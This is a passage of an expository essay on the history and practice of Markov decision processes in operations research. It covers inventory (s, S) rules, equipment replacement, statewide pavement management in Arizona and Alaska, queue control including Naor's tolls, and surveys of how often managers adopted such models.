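
| Items after the delivery | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month one | 2 | 6.06 | 8.13 | 8.19 |
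| Month two | 0 | 4.25 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Month three | 0 | 3 | 2 | −1 |

An order pays if the figure for the new stock level, further right in the same row, exceeds the current figure by more than the fixed charge of 4. In month one, going from zero items to three gains 6.19, but going from one to three gains only 2.13. In month three, no order gains more than 3, so none pays. The figures in a row never rise again after falling, so ordering pays only when the stock is low.

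In longer problems, the fixed charge can produce rows with several peaks. If a row read 0, 6, 3, 8, the manager should order with no items in stock, not order with one, and order again with two, because moving from 3 to 8 gains more than the fixed charge of 4. No single reorder point would describe that policy. *K-Convexity in ℜn* (Gallego and Sethi, 2004) explains that researchers in the 1950s found the (s, S) rule appealing but could not prove it was best, because the value function lacked the simple curvature such proofs usually rely on.

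Herbert Scarf, a mathematician at Stanford, found the proof. According to INFORMS, he presented it at a symposium there in 1959, and it appeared in print the next year. The theorem requires that an order cost a fixed charge plus a constant price per unit. The expected holding and shortage costs must also be *convex*, meaning each further unit of surplus or shortage costs at least as much as the one before. Under these conditions, in each period some pair (s, S) is best, though the pair may change from one period to the next.

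Scarf's idea was to replace convexity with a weaker property that allows small bumps. A cost function f is *K-convex* if, for any stock levels y ≤ y′ and any θ between 0 and 1,

f(θy + (1 − θ)y′) ≤ θ·f(y) + (1 − θ)·(K + f(y′))

On a graph, this means that the curve between y and y′ never rises above a straight line drawn from the curve at y to a point K above the curve at y′. The row 0, 6, 3, 8, turned into costs by changing the signs, fails this test. If the costs pass it, then once the stock is too high for an order to repay its fixed charge, ordering is not worthwhile at any higher stock level either.

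*Stochastic Inventory Control*, a chapter of lecture notes from 2009, sets out the rest of the proof for a shop that keeps a waiting list when it runs out. The costs after the last period are convex, and so K-convex as well. If the future costs at the end of some period are K-convex, they remain so after averaging over demand and adding that period's holding and shortage costs. An (s, S) rule is therefore best in that period. The costs that result from following it are K-convex too, which allows the same argument for the period before. The proof works backwards just as the shop's calculation did, but passes a property from month to month instead of a set of figures. (The three-month shop turns customers away and has limited space, so this version doesn't strictly cover it, but the table settles that case directly.)

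*Optimality of (s, S) Policies in the Infinite Horizon Dynamic Inventory Problem* later extended the result by showing that a limiting pair is best for a business with no planned end, and proved similar results for deliveries that take time. But according to the lecture notes, small changes in the assumptions can destroy such properties. Arrow and colleagues had already noted that discounts on large orders would change the rule. A delivery charge shared by two products also complicates it, because whether to order one depends on the stock of both, and the reorder point becomes a region of stock combinations. In 2004, Gallego and Sethi were still looking for a general proof for several products.

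### What the manager received

The analyst could give the shop's manager the whole solution as a short rule. If the shelf was empty, the manager would order three items in month one and two in month two, and otherwise order nothing. For a store with no closing date and steady conditions, the rule was even shorter, with one reorder point and one maximum stock level for each item. The manager could follow either rule without knowing the probabilities or the value function.

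The analyst also needed to estimate the pattern of demand and the cost of ordering. Arrow and colleagues mention demand estimates that others had made for the Bell Telephone Company and the Navy's medical branch. Sales records can understate demand because they leave out customers who found the shelf empty. For ordering costs, Puterman and Chan (2021), in *Examples and Applications*, a chapter of a textbook on Markov decision processes, point out that the fixed part, such as administration and shipping, can be hard to separate from the cost per unit.

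Analysts consider the cost of a shortage the hardest to determine because it includes lost goodwill. The shop's figures included only the lost sale. If each item a customer wanted but couldn't get also cost the shop more than 1.33 in future business, the shop should order one item when its shelf is empty, even in the last month. If that added cost were above 4, it should order two. Sometimes the cost of a shortage is the price of getting the item elsewhere. In an exercise in *Stochastic Decision Theory* (Núñez-Queija, 2009), a depot with the same pattern of demand buys missing items directly from the factory at €300 each.

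A naval depot had neither a selling price nor customers who might go elsewhere. Arrow and colleagues thought that an organisation would know roughly how much damage a shortage would do, and suggested checking the penalty by calculating the risk of running out that it implies. For a single period with bell-shaped demand, a penalty 100 times the cost of stocking another unit implies accepting a risk of about 0.3 per cent, and a penalty ten times that cost implies about 5 per cent. A manager who cannot put a price on a missing part may well be able to judge those percentages. Earlier writers had started from such a percentage, but Arrow and colleagues wanted to state the costs behind it. Seventy years later, Puterman and Chan suggest that a manager who cannot price shortages should instead set a target, such as meeting 95 per cent of orders from stock, and have the solver treat it as a constraint.

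The depot also served a larger organisation, and the depot's head could not know how one order would affect all the other depots. Arrow and colleagues proposed that headquarters set internal prices so that each depot would serve the whole organisation by maximising its own net revenue. Headquarters would then have set the depot's objective before any analyst calculated s and S.

Simple rules mattered because there were many items to manage and people without mathematical training had to use the rules. A storekeeper using two bins didn't have to count stock, since opening the second bin was the signal to order. Klein cites two RAND authors who rewrote the theory for a military audience in 1955 and said their main concern was "practicability of application rather than elegance or generality".

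Researchers also tried to reduce the data that a rule required. A team at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, funded by the Navy, interviewed managers at 15 companies and published its methods in 1960. The team showed that if costs rise with the square of the distance from a target, the best decision depends only on average future demand, so the analyst doesn't need the probability of every possible level of demand. To forecast the average, the team took the previous forecast and added a fraction of its latest error. This required storing only one number per item, which mattered on the computers of the day.

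RAND also tried to teach the reasoning behind the rules. In its game *Monopologs*, Air Force staff managed the supply of an aircraft part and saw the results of their orders. Players generated random demand with a paper dial that they cut out and mounted on plywood.

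## How did they use it to decide when to repair or replace equipment?

In a Markov decision process for equipment replacement, the state is the age or condition of a machine, and the actions are to keep it, repair it or replace it. An old machine costs more to run and breaks down more often, but buying a new one is a large immediate expense. This problem also helped give the field its name, since Bellman wrote his 1957 paper on a "Markovian decision process" in connection with an equipment replacement problem that Stuart Dreyfus was studying at RAND.

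### Keep or buy

Bellman (1955), in *Notes in the Theory of Dynamic Programming*, had already worked out a simple case, following a RAND monograph by Armen Alchian. A machine of age t earns n(t) a year after upkeep and has a trade-in value of s(t), and a new machine costs p. With a discount factor β, the best total from a machine of age t is

V(t) = max of [ n(t) + β · V(t + 1), s(t) − p + n(0) + β · V(1) ]

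The first expression is for keeping the machine another year and the second is for buying a new one. Nothing in this version is random. An owner who starts with a new machine should keep it to some age T and then replace it. To find T, the owner works out the total for each possible replacement age and picks the age with the largest total.

Bellman then noticed that this answer doesn't cover a machine that is already older than T. Replacing such a machine at once may be a mistake. Suppose a delivery firm pays 100 for a new van, and dealers offer very little for one whose warranty has run out.

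| Age of the van | Trade-in value | Earnings if kept another year |
|---|---|---|
| New | – | 60 |
| 1 | 70 | 50 |
| 2 | 60 | 45 |
| 3 | 5 | 40 |
| 4 | 5 | 30 |

A firm that replaces its van every year makes 60 + 70 − 100 = 30 a year. Replacing every two years makes an average of 35, every three years 20 and every four years 25, so two years is best. But if the firm inherits a three-year-old van, it should run it for another year, because the van will earn 40 and lose no trade-in value, which is more than the average of 35 from starting the two-year cycle now. At age four the van would earn only 30, so the firm should then trade it in. The full policy is to keep a van of age one, trade at two, keep at three and trade at four. Bellman remarked that suitable earnings and trade-in values can produce any number of these switches between keeping and trading.

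Bellman considered it more realistic to allow for technical progress. This requires a second state variable, the date, because a machine bought in five years may be better than any on sale today. The resulting equation was harder to solve. *A generalized equipment replacement study*, another RAND paper, covers Bellman's formula for the simple case and a way of computing answers for more realistic ones.

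In *On the Computational Solution of Dynamic-Programming Processes — XV*, Dreyfus (1958) studied a problem from tyre manufacturing about when to replace the parts of a machine with two identical parts. The state has to include the condition of both parts, since the best time to replace one may depend on the other's condition. M. W. Sasieni had already published a replacement policy for this machine. Dreyfus showed that it was not the best and computed better policies for several numerical cases.

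### Howard's car

Howard's 1960 book includes a larger problem, about a car owner who decides every three months whether to keep a car or trade it for another. Paul Jensen later rebuilt it as a spreadsheet in *Dynamic Programming Examples*, from Operations Research Models and Methods. The state is the car's age in quarters, from 1 to 40. The owner has 41 possible actions: keep the car, or trade it for one of any age from new to 39 quarters. Older cars are cheaper to buy but cost more to run and are more likely to fail. For example, a 28-quarter-old car has a 15 per cent chance of failing in the next quarter. A failed car counts as 40 quarters old.

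With 41 actions in each of 40 states, the number of policies has 65 digits. But the problem is simpler than it looks. In Howard's improvement step, the score for trading the present car for one of age k is

trade-in value of the present car − price of the other car − its running cost + expected relative value next quarter

Only the first term depends on the present car, so the best car to buy is the same for every owner who trades. The solver needs to find that car only once per round. It can then compare buying it with keeping the present car, for each of the 40 ages.

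Policy iteration reached the best policy in seven steps, and Jensen's spreadsheet produced the same sequence of policies as Howard's book. Under the best policy, the owner buys a three-year-old car, keeps it until it is six and three-quarter years old, and then trades it for another three-year-old. If the car fails earlier, which happens in almost 6 per cent of quarters, the owner replaces it with a three-year-old. The average cost is about 151 a quarter. A newer car would be cheaper to run and less likely to fail, but not by enough to justify its higher price.

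MacQueen (1965), in *A Modified Dynamic Programming Method for Markovian Decision Problems*, compared three ways of solving a discounted version of the problem. Policy iteration took nine rounds. Value iteration, which counts back from an imaginary last period, was much slower to find the value of the best policy. Its estimate was 40.5 per cent too low after 25 steps and still 1.1 per cent too low after 160.

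MacQueen's own method used almost the same arithmetic as value iteration but also gave lower and upper limits on the true value of each state. Suppose that one more step would raise the estimate for every state by at least L. The step after that must raise every estimate by at least βL, the next by at least β²L, and so on. The true value of each state is therefore at least the present estimate plus L/(1 − β). The largest increase in any state gives an upper limit in the same way. For the toymaker with β = 0.9, three steps of value iteration starting from zero give an estimate of 9.2 for the value of a successful toy. The limits after the same three steps are 21.6 and 22.3, and the true value is 22.2.

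On the car problem, MacQueen's limits were within 1.3 per cent of the true value after 25 steps, and their midpoint was within 0.08 per cent. His method had also found the best policy by then, as had ordinary value iteration, which goes through exactly the same policies. But an analyst using ordinary value iteration would have had a badly wrong estimate of that policy's value and no good evidence that the policy was the best.

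Nine rounds of policy iteration can take more arithmetic than 25 steps of MacQueen's method. Each round requires solving 40 equations, which takes about 21,000 multiplications by standard elimination, while going through every action in every state takes about 3,200. On that count, MacQueen's method needs well under half as much arithmetic. But each equation in the car problem involves only a few of the unknowns, and a solver that exploited this could do the elimination with far fewer multiplications. MacQueen left open which method was better and expected his new method to be most useful for problems with many states.

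### A limit on wear

Under a *control-limit policy*, the operator runs a machine until its wear reaches a fixed level and then replaces it. Most maintenance managers would rather have this single number than a table with an entry for every state. Like the (s, S) rule for stock, this is a threshold policy. Considering only control-limit policies greatly reduces the number of options, since a machine with 50 levels of wear has only 51 of them.

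Cyrus Derman proved in 1963 that some control-limit policy is best for a simple maintenance model, according to the review of this work in Hatoyama (1979), in *On Optimal Policies for Multi-Repair-Type Markov Maintenance Models*. Derman assumed simple costs and a condition on how machines deteriorate, and Kolesar then allowed the running cost to depend on the machine's condition. With a fixed replacement cost, two conditions are enough:

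- A more worn machine costs at least as much to run as a less worn one.
- A more worn machine is at least as likely to end the period beyond any given level of wear. In symbols, the sum of p(y | x) over all levels y at or above j must not fall as x rises, whatever j is.

Analysts call the second condition *increasing failure rate*. It rules out machines that are more likely to fail when moderately worn than when badly worn.

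The proof works backwards from the last period, like the proof for stock levels. With no periods left, the future cost is zero at every level of wear. Suppose that, with some number of periods left, the lowest future cost never falls as wear increases. With one more period to go, running a more worn machine costs at least as much now, by the first condition, and leads on average to at least as high a cost later, by the second. The total cost of running the machine therefore never falls as wear increases, while the total cost of replacing it is the same at every level. If replacing is cheaper at one level of wear, it is also cheaper at every higher level, so a control limit is best. The lowest cost with the extra period included is the smaller of the two totals, so it never falls as wear increases either, and the same argument applies to the period before.

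The delivery van breaks these conditions because its replacement cost is not fixed. In Hatoyama's model, the cost of a repair may increase with wear, but the running cost has to increase by at least as much. Between the ages of two and three, the net cost of replacing the van jumps from 40 to 95 as its trade-in value falls, while a year's earnings fall by only 5. Hatoyama considered the conditions reasonable and not seriously restrictive. That may be true of a factory machine, but it is less plausible for vehicles with a second-hand market. Under Howard's policy, the owner of an almost new car should also trade it for a three-year-old one.

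Hatoyama extended the result to an operator with several spare machines and several kinds of repair shop. One of his examples is a taxi driver who owns more than one car and drives one while another is being repaired. The driver knows the car's condition, what kind of repair it needs and how many cars are already in each shop. Hatoyama proved that the driver needs a separate control limit for each combination of repair type and number of cars in each shop. The limit is higher for harder repairs, so at the same level of wear, the driver should sometimes send in a car that needs a small repair but keep driving one that needs major work.

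Kolesar's *Minimum Cost Replacement Under Markovian Deterioration* also gave an efficient way to compute a control limit, based on the simplex method for linear programmes. Other researchers dealt with managers who could not put a price on a breakdown. In *Optimal Replacement and Maintenance Under Markovian Deterioration with Probability Bounds on Failure*, Derman looked for the policy that maximises the average time between replacements while keeping the probability of certain bad outcomes below chosen levels. *Randomized Replacement Rules which Maximize the Expected Cycle Length of Equipment* shows that the best such policy for equipment that ages is a randomised control limit. The policy is randomised because of the extra constraint, just as the limit on the toymaker's advertising agency made a coin toss part of the best policy.

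### From one machine to a road network

*A Model for Equipment Replacement Decisions and Policies* describes how fleet managers at Phillips Petroleum used a program based on dynamic programming to decide when to replace individual highway tractors, and later to set replacement policies for cars and light trucks. A state highway department has a much larger problem of the same kind. Traffic and weather wear out thousands of miles of road, and one budget covers them all, so the department cannot decide about each mile separately.

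In the early 1980s, the Arizona Department of Transportation began using an MDP to plan maintenance for its entire 7,400-mile road network. Golabi, Kulkarni and Way (1982) describe the model in *A Statewide Pavement Management System*. The system used a linear programme to produce a maintenance policy for each mile, minimising the department's total cost of keeping the network at specified standards.

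Kulkarni also worked on a similar system for Alaska. *Organizational Implementation and Application of Alaska's Pavement Management System*, by Johnson, Connor and Kulkarni, explains how such a model works. Analysts first sort the roads into categories by features that maintenance doesn't change, such as traffic and climate. They then divide the roads in each category into one-mile segments and assign each segment to a *condition state*, which is a combination of measurements, such as a roughness of 65 inches per mile with 5 per cent of the surface cracked. They use a combination instead of a simpler overall score because two roads with the same score may need different treatments. For each state and treatment, they estimate how likely the segment is to be in each possible condition afterwards.

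The linear programme solves for the share of each category that is in each condition state and receives each treatment. These shares play the same role as the toymaker's shares of weeks, but they are shares of the road network at one time, so a one in ten chance of deterioration means that about a tenth of the miles will deteriorate.

Suppose a department has 1,000 miles of similar road, each mile either good or poor. A tenth of the good miles become poor every year. Resurfacing a poor mile costs $100,000 and makes it good by the next year. Management will accept at most 200 poor miles. To keep the network's condition steady, the department must resurface as many miles each year as deteriorate. The cheapest plan keeps 800 miles good and 200 poor. Every year 80 good miles deteriorate and the department resurfaces 80 poor ones, at a cost of $8 million.

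If the 1,000 miles were a single machine, the solution would be a randomised policy that repairs a poor machine with probability 2/5. For a road network, the same policy means treating two of every five poor miles. The standard also determines the budget. If management allowed only 100 poor miles, 90 miles would deteriorate each year and the cost would rise to $9 million.

This plan describes the steady condition that the department wants to reach. Most networks don't start in that condition, so the Alaskan model also computes a short-term policy for reaching it over a chosen number of years.

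### What Arizona saved

Golabi and colleagues report that the system saved Arizona $14 million in its first year, fiscal year 1980–81. That was almost a third of the state's budget for preserving its roads. They forecast savings of another $101 million over the next four years. The project won a national award for management science in 1982.

A saving of this kind has to be estimated, because a department's accounts show what it spent but not what it would have spent otherwise. Johnson and colleagues describe how Alaska's department made the estimate. It took its actual repair costs over ten years for its two largest categories of road and used the model's predictions of wear to extend them to the other categories. It then compared the total with the annual cost of the model's long-term plan, which was lower by $3.9 million a year on a budget of $32.2 million, or about 12 per cent. The saving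 is a projection, and both sides of the comparison rely on the model, so errors in the predicted rates of wear could affect the result.

A plausible reason for the saving is that the model treated each mile separately, so the department could leave alone the miles still in good condition. Alaska had been resurfacing the whole of an old construction project at once because all of it was the same age.

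Hudson and Haas (2015), in *Quantifying the Benefits of Pavement Asset Management*, give a later estimate for Arizona based on measurements of the roads. An average road took 14.8 years to reach the highest tolerable roughness in 1981–83 and 16.8 years in 1993–95. Hudson and Haas put the benefits over 16 years at $423 million and the cost of running the system at $8.3 million. They concede that better materials and construction may have contributed, but say that if the system produced only half the benefits, that half would still be about 25 times the cost.

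This is stronger evidence that Arizona's roads improved than that the MDP caused the improvement. The one-half is an assumption, and the comparison doesn't include a similar state without such a system. The department had also begun to collect and use road data systematically, which might have helped even with a cruder way of choosing repairs.

The model stayed in use for a long time. In *20/30 Hindsight*, Wang and Zaniewski (1996) describe a system that still represented wear as a Markov process and used linear programming to find the cheapest plan for the whole network. Ten years later, the department was replacing it. In *Development and Implementation of Arizona Department of Transportation (ADOT) Pavement Management System*, Zaghloul, Helali and Bekheet (2006) write that the probabilistic tools had been adequate for the department's original needs. But the department now also wanted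 to plan routine maintenance and individual repair projects, which the old software did not support.

The new software came from Stantec, which employed Zaghloul and colleagues. It predicts wear with curves fitted to past measurements, and selects possible treatments with decision trees, which are sets of yes-or-no questions about a road's condition. It still searches for the best programme of work under a budget or a required standard. Stantec tested it by comparing its predictions from 2000 onward with what happened up to 2003, and the department found the results acceptable. Zaghloul and colleagues do not claim that the MDP's recommendations for the network had been bad.

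### Who decided what in Alaska

Alaska's highway department set up separate committees for managers and technical staff, so it is clear who supplied each part of the model. The management committees, which included the commissioner, the deputy commissioner and the directors, chose the long-term condition that each category of road should reach, and so committed the department to a particular budget. The model showed that a six-year transition to those conditions would cost about 20 per cent more than a ten-year one, and they chose ten years.

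The technical committees consisted of people from design, planning, materials, construction and maintenance. They reviewed the data, supplied regional costs and advised on how to divide the roads into more than 70 categories. After the solver produced its first list of repairs, they also decided where each project should begin and end, because the one-mile segments often stopped at places where an engineer would not end a job.

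In parts of Alaska, the ground under the road is frozen year-round, and where it thaws the road can sink by up to four feet a year. Resurfacing doesn't stop the sinking, so the department left about 210 miles with extensive sinking out of the optimisation and estimated the cost of levelling them separately.

The planners had expected the management committees to want only an executive summary, but the managers asked so many questions that they received the full technical briefing. The first list of projects came three years after the software was finished. The department then put about 90 per cent of the listed projects into its six-year plan. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to the years of meetings, in which staff at every level could raise objections before the recommendations arrived. They had good reason to present their own project as a success, but the 90 per cent figure is a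 record of what the department did.

Managers also used the model for questions other than which repair to make next. Just before the system came into use, Alaska raised the legal load on a pair of truck axles from 34,000 to 38,000 pounds. A calculation based only on cracking from repeated loads suggested that roads would wear out 28 per cent sooner, at an extra cost of $12 million a year. But the department usually had to repair a road for roughness and ruts before it needed repair for that kind of cracking, and the heavier trucks would increase roughness and ruts by only about 7.5 per cent. With roughness and ruts included, the estimated extra cost was $3.1 million a year.

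Some of the model's recommendations depended heavily on the engineers' judgement. The solver's results favoured sealing cracks every year in the wet coastal zone, where the benefits were 3.5 times the cost, but in the dry interior the benefits only equalled the cost. Both figures came from estimates by engineers and maintenance supervisors, who thought that unsealed roads would last half as long as sealed ones on the coast and three-quarters as long in the interior. The cost was based on crews resealing every crack each year, although a seal might last up to five years. Johnson and colleagues reported that the department was already revising these assumptions, and called for research to check the estimates.

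## How did they use it to control queues?

A queue changes at irregular times, whenever a customer arrives or leaves, whereas a shopkeeper can count stock once a month and a highway department can plan repairs once a year. In a Markov decision process for a queue, the state is usually the number of customers present, and the manager decides whom to admit, how fast to serve or whom to serve next. The "customers" may be people at a counter, machines awaiting repair or messages on a communications line.

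Queues form even when the server has time to spare, because arrivals bunch together and some customers take longer than others. Suppose a clerk needs ten minutes per customer on average. Under the usual assumptions, customers wait an average of ten minutes before their turn if the clerk is busy half the time, and 90 minutes if the clerk is busy nine-tenths of the time.

For a long time, queueing theorists mostly calculated such waits rather than trying to control the queues. Stidham (2001), in *Applied Probability in Operations Research*, recalls that people defined the subject this way in the mid-1960s. Theorists had solved so many of the standard cases that some declared queueing theory dead.

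### A clock with one speed

A repair shop might receive one job per hour on average. The mechanic finishes one job per hour alone, or two per hour with a helper. The helper costs 4 an hour, and delay costs the owner of each job in the shop 1 an hour. The manager wants to know when to call the helper.

Queueing theorists usually start by assuming that the times between arrivals and the service times follow exponential distributions. The chance that a job arrives or leaves in the next minute is then the same however long ago the last event happened, so the state need not record how long the current job has taken so far. Howard thought that exponential times seldom arose in management problems.

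The analysis is difficult because events come at different rates. An empty shop has one event an hour, a mechanic working alone has two, and a mechanic with a helper has three. If an analyst counts back from an imaginary last event, ten events take five hours on average without the helper and three hours and twenty minutes with one, so it is unfair to compare the two over the same number of events. Howard's semi-Markov method accounts for the different rates and would find the best policy for this particular shop. But a proof that some simple rule is best for every such shop usually works backward one step at a time, and it is much easier if all steps have the same average length.

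Lippman (1975), in *Applying a New Device in the Optimization of Exponential Queuing Systems*, gave them the same length by redefining when a step ends. The trick, now called *uniformization*, is to add imaginary events at which nothing happens. In the repair shop, a clock ticks three times an hour on average, whatever the state, with these probabilities at each tick:

| Shop | A job arrives | A job leaves | Nothing happens |
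|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Mechanic alone | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Mechanic and helper | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

Jobs still arrive and leave at their original rates, but the model is now an ordinary MDP with steps that average twenty minutes. In general, if events occur at rate ν(x) in state x, the clock rate Λ must be at least as high as every ν(x). Each probability of moving to another state is multiplied by ν(x)/Λ, and the process stays where it is with probability 1 − ν(x)/Λ (Bispo and Lima, *Controlled Markov Chains*, 2002).

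A course blog post, *lecture 9* (2014), traces the idea to Jensen in 1953. Lippman used it to find the form of the best policy in three previously published queueing models, using the kind of backward proof familiar from stock control. The method requires an upper limit on the rate of events, which some queues lack. For instance, if every waiting customer may give up at any moment, events come faster as the queue grows. *Countable-State, Continuous-Time Dynamic Programming with Structure* considers a sequence of problems with increasingly fast clocks and shows that structure common to all of them carries over to the original problem.

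Puterman and Chan instead divide time into fixed steps so short that two events are very unlikely to occur in the same step. This method is easier to explain, but it is an approximation and needs many more steps.

### When to call the helper

Let d(i) be the extra cost, now and later, of having i jobs in the shop instead of i − 1. This is a difference between two of Howard's relative values, with the sign reversed because the model counts costs. The helper gets one more job per hour out of the shop, so the manager should call the helper when d(i) is above 4. Policy iteration gives these figures under the best policy:

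| Jobs in the shop | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of the last one, d(i) | 2.67 | 4.33 | 5.33 | 6.33 |

The mechanic should therefore work alone when there is one job and have a helper when there are two or more. The average cost is 2.67 an hour, compared with 3 if the helper is there whenever there is work. Puterman and Chan warn that the costs in queueing models are somewhat arbitrary and advise analysts to try other values. In this example, the rule stays the same for any helper's wage between 2 and 5.

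This is a threshold policy, like the (s, S) rule for stock. It works because each additional job costs more than the one before, since a longer queue takes longer to clear. Analysts can prove this for classes of queues with the same backward argument they use for stock levels and worn machines.

The extra costs do not always rise in this way. Suppose that the shop has room for only three jobs, loses nothing by turning others away, and pays the helper 1.80 an hour. The best policy is then to call the helper only when there are exactly two jobs, because clearing a space in a full shop mostly lets in another job that could have been turned away for free. This policy costs 1.47 an hour, compared with 1.49 for the best threshold policy.

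### Whom to serve first

Now suppose the mechanic has two kinds of job. A lorry costs its owner 3 for every hour in the shop and takes two hours to repair on average. A van costs its owner 2 an hour and takes half an hour. If one of each is waiting, repairing the lorry first delays the van by two hours, which costs 4. Repairing the van first delays the lorry by half an hour, which costs 1.50. The van should go first, even though an hour's delay to the lorry costs more.

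In general, the mechanic should choose the job with the largest product c · μ, where c is its waiting cost per hour and μ is its service rate (one divided by its average repair time). The product is 2 × 2 = 4 for the van and 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for the lorry. Pattipati (2004) gives a rule of this form for queues with exponential times: serve the nonempty queue with the highest index. The index doesn't depend on how many jobs are waiting or how often they arrive, so the analyst has less to estimate.

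The rule requires a single server and waiting costs that grow in proportion to time. Jobs must arrive at the same rates whatever the mechanic does, and leave once they are repaired. With exponential repair times, the mechanic must also be free to stop work on a lorry when a van arrives and resume it later without loss. If interruptions are impossible, the rule still gives the best fixed order of priority when arrivals are random and independent, even if repair times are not exponential. The rule can fail if jobs have deadlines. It can also fail if switching between kinds of job takes time, because a mechanic who always followed it might spend much of the day changing tools.

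Priorities in a queue mainly determine who waits. In *Characterization and Optimization of Achievable Performance in General Queueing Systems*, Federgruen and Groenevelt studied which combinations of average waits a manager can achieve by choosing priorities.

With several servers, the manager must also decide where to send each arrival. Winston proved that joining the shortest queue gives the lowest average delay if the servers are identical and the times are exponential, according to *Two sample applications of MDP and FPI*, a researcher's web page. The same page describes optical networks with too many states for full policy iteration, so researchers carry out only the first round and estimate the relative values they need by simulation.

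### Naor's toll

In 1964 Wayne Leeman wrote to the journal *Operations Research* that it was surprising that queueing theorists in a capitalist economy recommended only administrative measures and never prices. The short exchange that followed contained no mathematics, which Naor (1969) later supplied in *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls*.

In Naor's model, customers arrive at random at a single server, see how many others are present, and either join or leave for good. Suppose that on average one customer arrives per hour and the server can serve one per hour, a completed service is worth 5, and each hour in the queue or in service costs 1. A customer who finds i others present expects to spend i + 1 hours there, for a net benefit of 5 − (i + 1). Customers who consider only their own benefit therefore join if they find at most four others, so the system holds up to five people.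 A customer who finds four others expects to gain nothing by joining, but Naor assumes that customers join in case of a tie.

A planner who wants the largest total benefit for all customers would compare different limits. Because arrivals and services are equally fast, a queue with limit n spends the same share of time at every length from 0 to n. It is full for 1/(n + 1) of the time, so it accepts n/(n + 1) customers an hour, and it holds n/2 people on average. The net benefit per hour is

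5n/(n + 1) − n/2

| Limit | Customers served per hour | Average number present | Net benefit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.0 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 1.67 |

The best limit is two. Raising it to five serves one more customer every six hours, but doubles the average time customers spend in the system, from 1.5 hours to 3.

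The planner's problem is an *admission control* problem, and uniformization turns it into an MDP. Write λ for the arrival rate, μ for the service rate, C for the hourly waiting cost and R for the value of a service. With Λ = λ + μ, the optimality equation for a queue of i customers is

g/Λ + v(i) = −C·i/Λ + (λ/Λ) · max[ v(i), R + v(i + 1) ] + (μ/Λ) · v(i − 1)

where g is the gain per hour and, for an empty queue, v(0) replaces v(i − 1). The planner should admit a customer if R is at least v(i) − v(i + 1), the loss from having one more person in the system. With Naor's model and these numbers, the losses from a first, second and third customer happen to be the same as in the repair shop, at 2.67, 4.33 and 5.33. The service is worth 5, so the planner admits the second customer but not the third.

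The third customer would still make a profit of 2 by joining, because their own wait would cost only 3. The other 2.33 of the loss would fall on later arrivals, who would wait longer or find the queue full.

Even before optimising, Naor saw reason to doubt that the customers' own limit was best, because it depends on the value of the service, the waiting cost and the speed of the server, but not on how many other people want to be served. With the figures above, that limit is always five. Naor calculated that the best limit is four when one customer arrives every ten hours and falls to one when four arrive every hour.

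A toll can close the gap. If the toll is above 2 and no higher than 3, a customer who finds one other person present still joins, and a customer who finds two does not. But with a toll of 2.50, customers keep a total of 0.67 an hour after paying it, compared with 1.67 when joining was free, and the collector takes in 1.67. The customers are better off only if they get enough of the money back, which Naor's argument assumes is possible. The planner could also forbid anyone to join when two people are present, which would leave the customers with the full 2.33. Naor thought this would need very careful explaining, since it seems to contradict common sense.

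Hassin and Haviv's *To Queue or Not to Queue* describes a scheme of Hassin's that controls the queue without a toll or a limit. Each new arrival goes straight to the server, pushing everyone else back one place, and people may leave at any time. The person at the back delays nobody, because all later arrivals go in front, so that person's best choice is also the planner's. In the example, a customer in second place who will leave if pushed to third has a one in three chance of being served and expects to wait another hour, for a net benefit of 5/3 − 1 = 0.67. In third place, the same calculation gives 5/4 − 1.5 = −0.25, so the customer leaves and the queue never stays above two. One weakness is that people near the back could leave and rejoin as new arrivals.

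### The customers and the planner

The jobs in the repair shop made no decisions that affected the length of the queue. In Naor's queue, customers do make such decisions, each maximising their own net benefit, while a planner outside the system maximises the total. The analyst works for the planner, and the planner's model represents customers only by an arrival rate, a waiting cost and a reward.

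The planner therefore has to do more than calculate the best limit. Spare parts don't make decisions, so a planner can simply apply the (s, S) rule to them, but customers choose whether to join the queue, and those who find two people in it still gain by joining. The planner has to change either what customers are allowed to do or what they get for doing it. The toll changes what they get, and each customer still optimises as before.

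The planner's objective is also a choice. Naor's total gives a gain of 1 the same weight whoever receives it. An owner who keeps the tolls would have a different objective. If the service were worth 4.50, the owner would earn most by charging 3.50 and admitting one customer at a time, although a limit of two would still be best for the total. *Social and Monopoly Optimization in Observable Queues* notes that, in Naor's model, the owner's limit is never above the planner's, and the planner's is never above the customers'.

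The conflict does not depend on Naor's exact assumptions. Yechiali (1971) allowed more general patterns of arrival and found that the best policies still limit the queue, but that self-interest does not in general lead customers to the policy that is best for everybody. *A Characterization of Optimal Queueing Regimes* (2024) shows that in its model, whatever the order of service, customers err only by staying when leaving would be better for everyone together, because staying is in a customer's own interest whenever it is best for the group.

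In other systems, too few people join. Hassin and Haviv imagine a shuttle that leaves as soon as it has seven passengers, next to a stop where the average wait for a bus is five minutes. One commuter arrives per minute. If everyone took the shuttle, the average wait would be three minutes. But a commuter who finds the shuttle empty expects to wait six minutes for it to fill, and so takes the bus. Each later commuter does the same, so the shuttle never leaves. The planner would have to pay the first passengers to wait.

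## Did managers follow the recommendations, or already decide as the model says?

Analysts published many Markov decision processes (MDPs), but managers put few of the resulting policies into practice. For *Real Applications of Markov Decision Processes* (1985), the operations researcher D. J. White looked for studies whose results had been implemented or had at least influenced a decision. In the first few years of searching, White found few implementations, although more and more people seemed to be describing problems as MDPs.

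White then widened the criteria in *Further Real Applications of Markov Decision Processes* (1988) to include analyses that merely used real data. A study that only fitted a model to a depot's sales records would now qualify, though it would have failed the 1985 test. In *A Survey of Applications of Markov Decision Processes* (1993), White classified papers by their use of real data, their results about the form of the best policy, and their special computing methods. Because the criteria changed, the three surveys can't show whether managers were using MDPs more. Arizona's highway system would have met even the 1985 test, but it was unusual.

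Later reviewers were not much more positive about the method's practical use. Boucherie and van Dijk (2017), in *Markov Decision Processes in Practice*, collected applications from hospitals, transport, factories and telephone networks, but wrote that practical development had seemed to come to a halt. Frederick Hillier, co-author of a well-known operations research textbook, writes in the foreword that he had long been frustrated by how few publications described real uses. He thought the situation had been better in the 1980s, when White's first surveys appeared. Rust (2019), in *Has Dynamic Programming Improved Decision Making?*, says the method has had a "revolutionary impact" on several academic fields but has rarely improved the decisions of people and firms.

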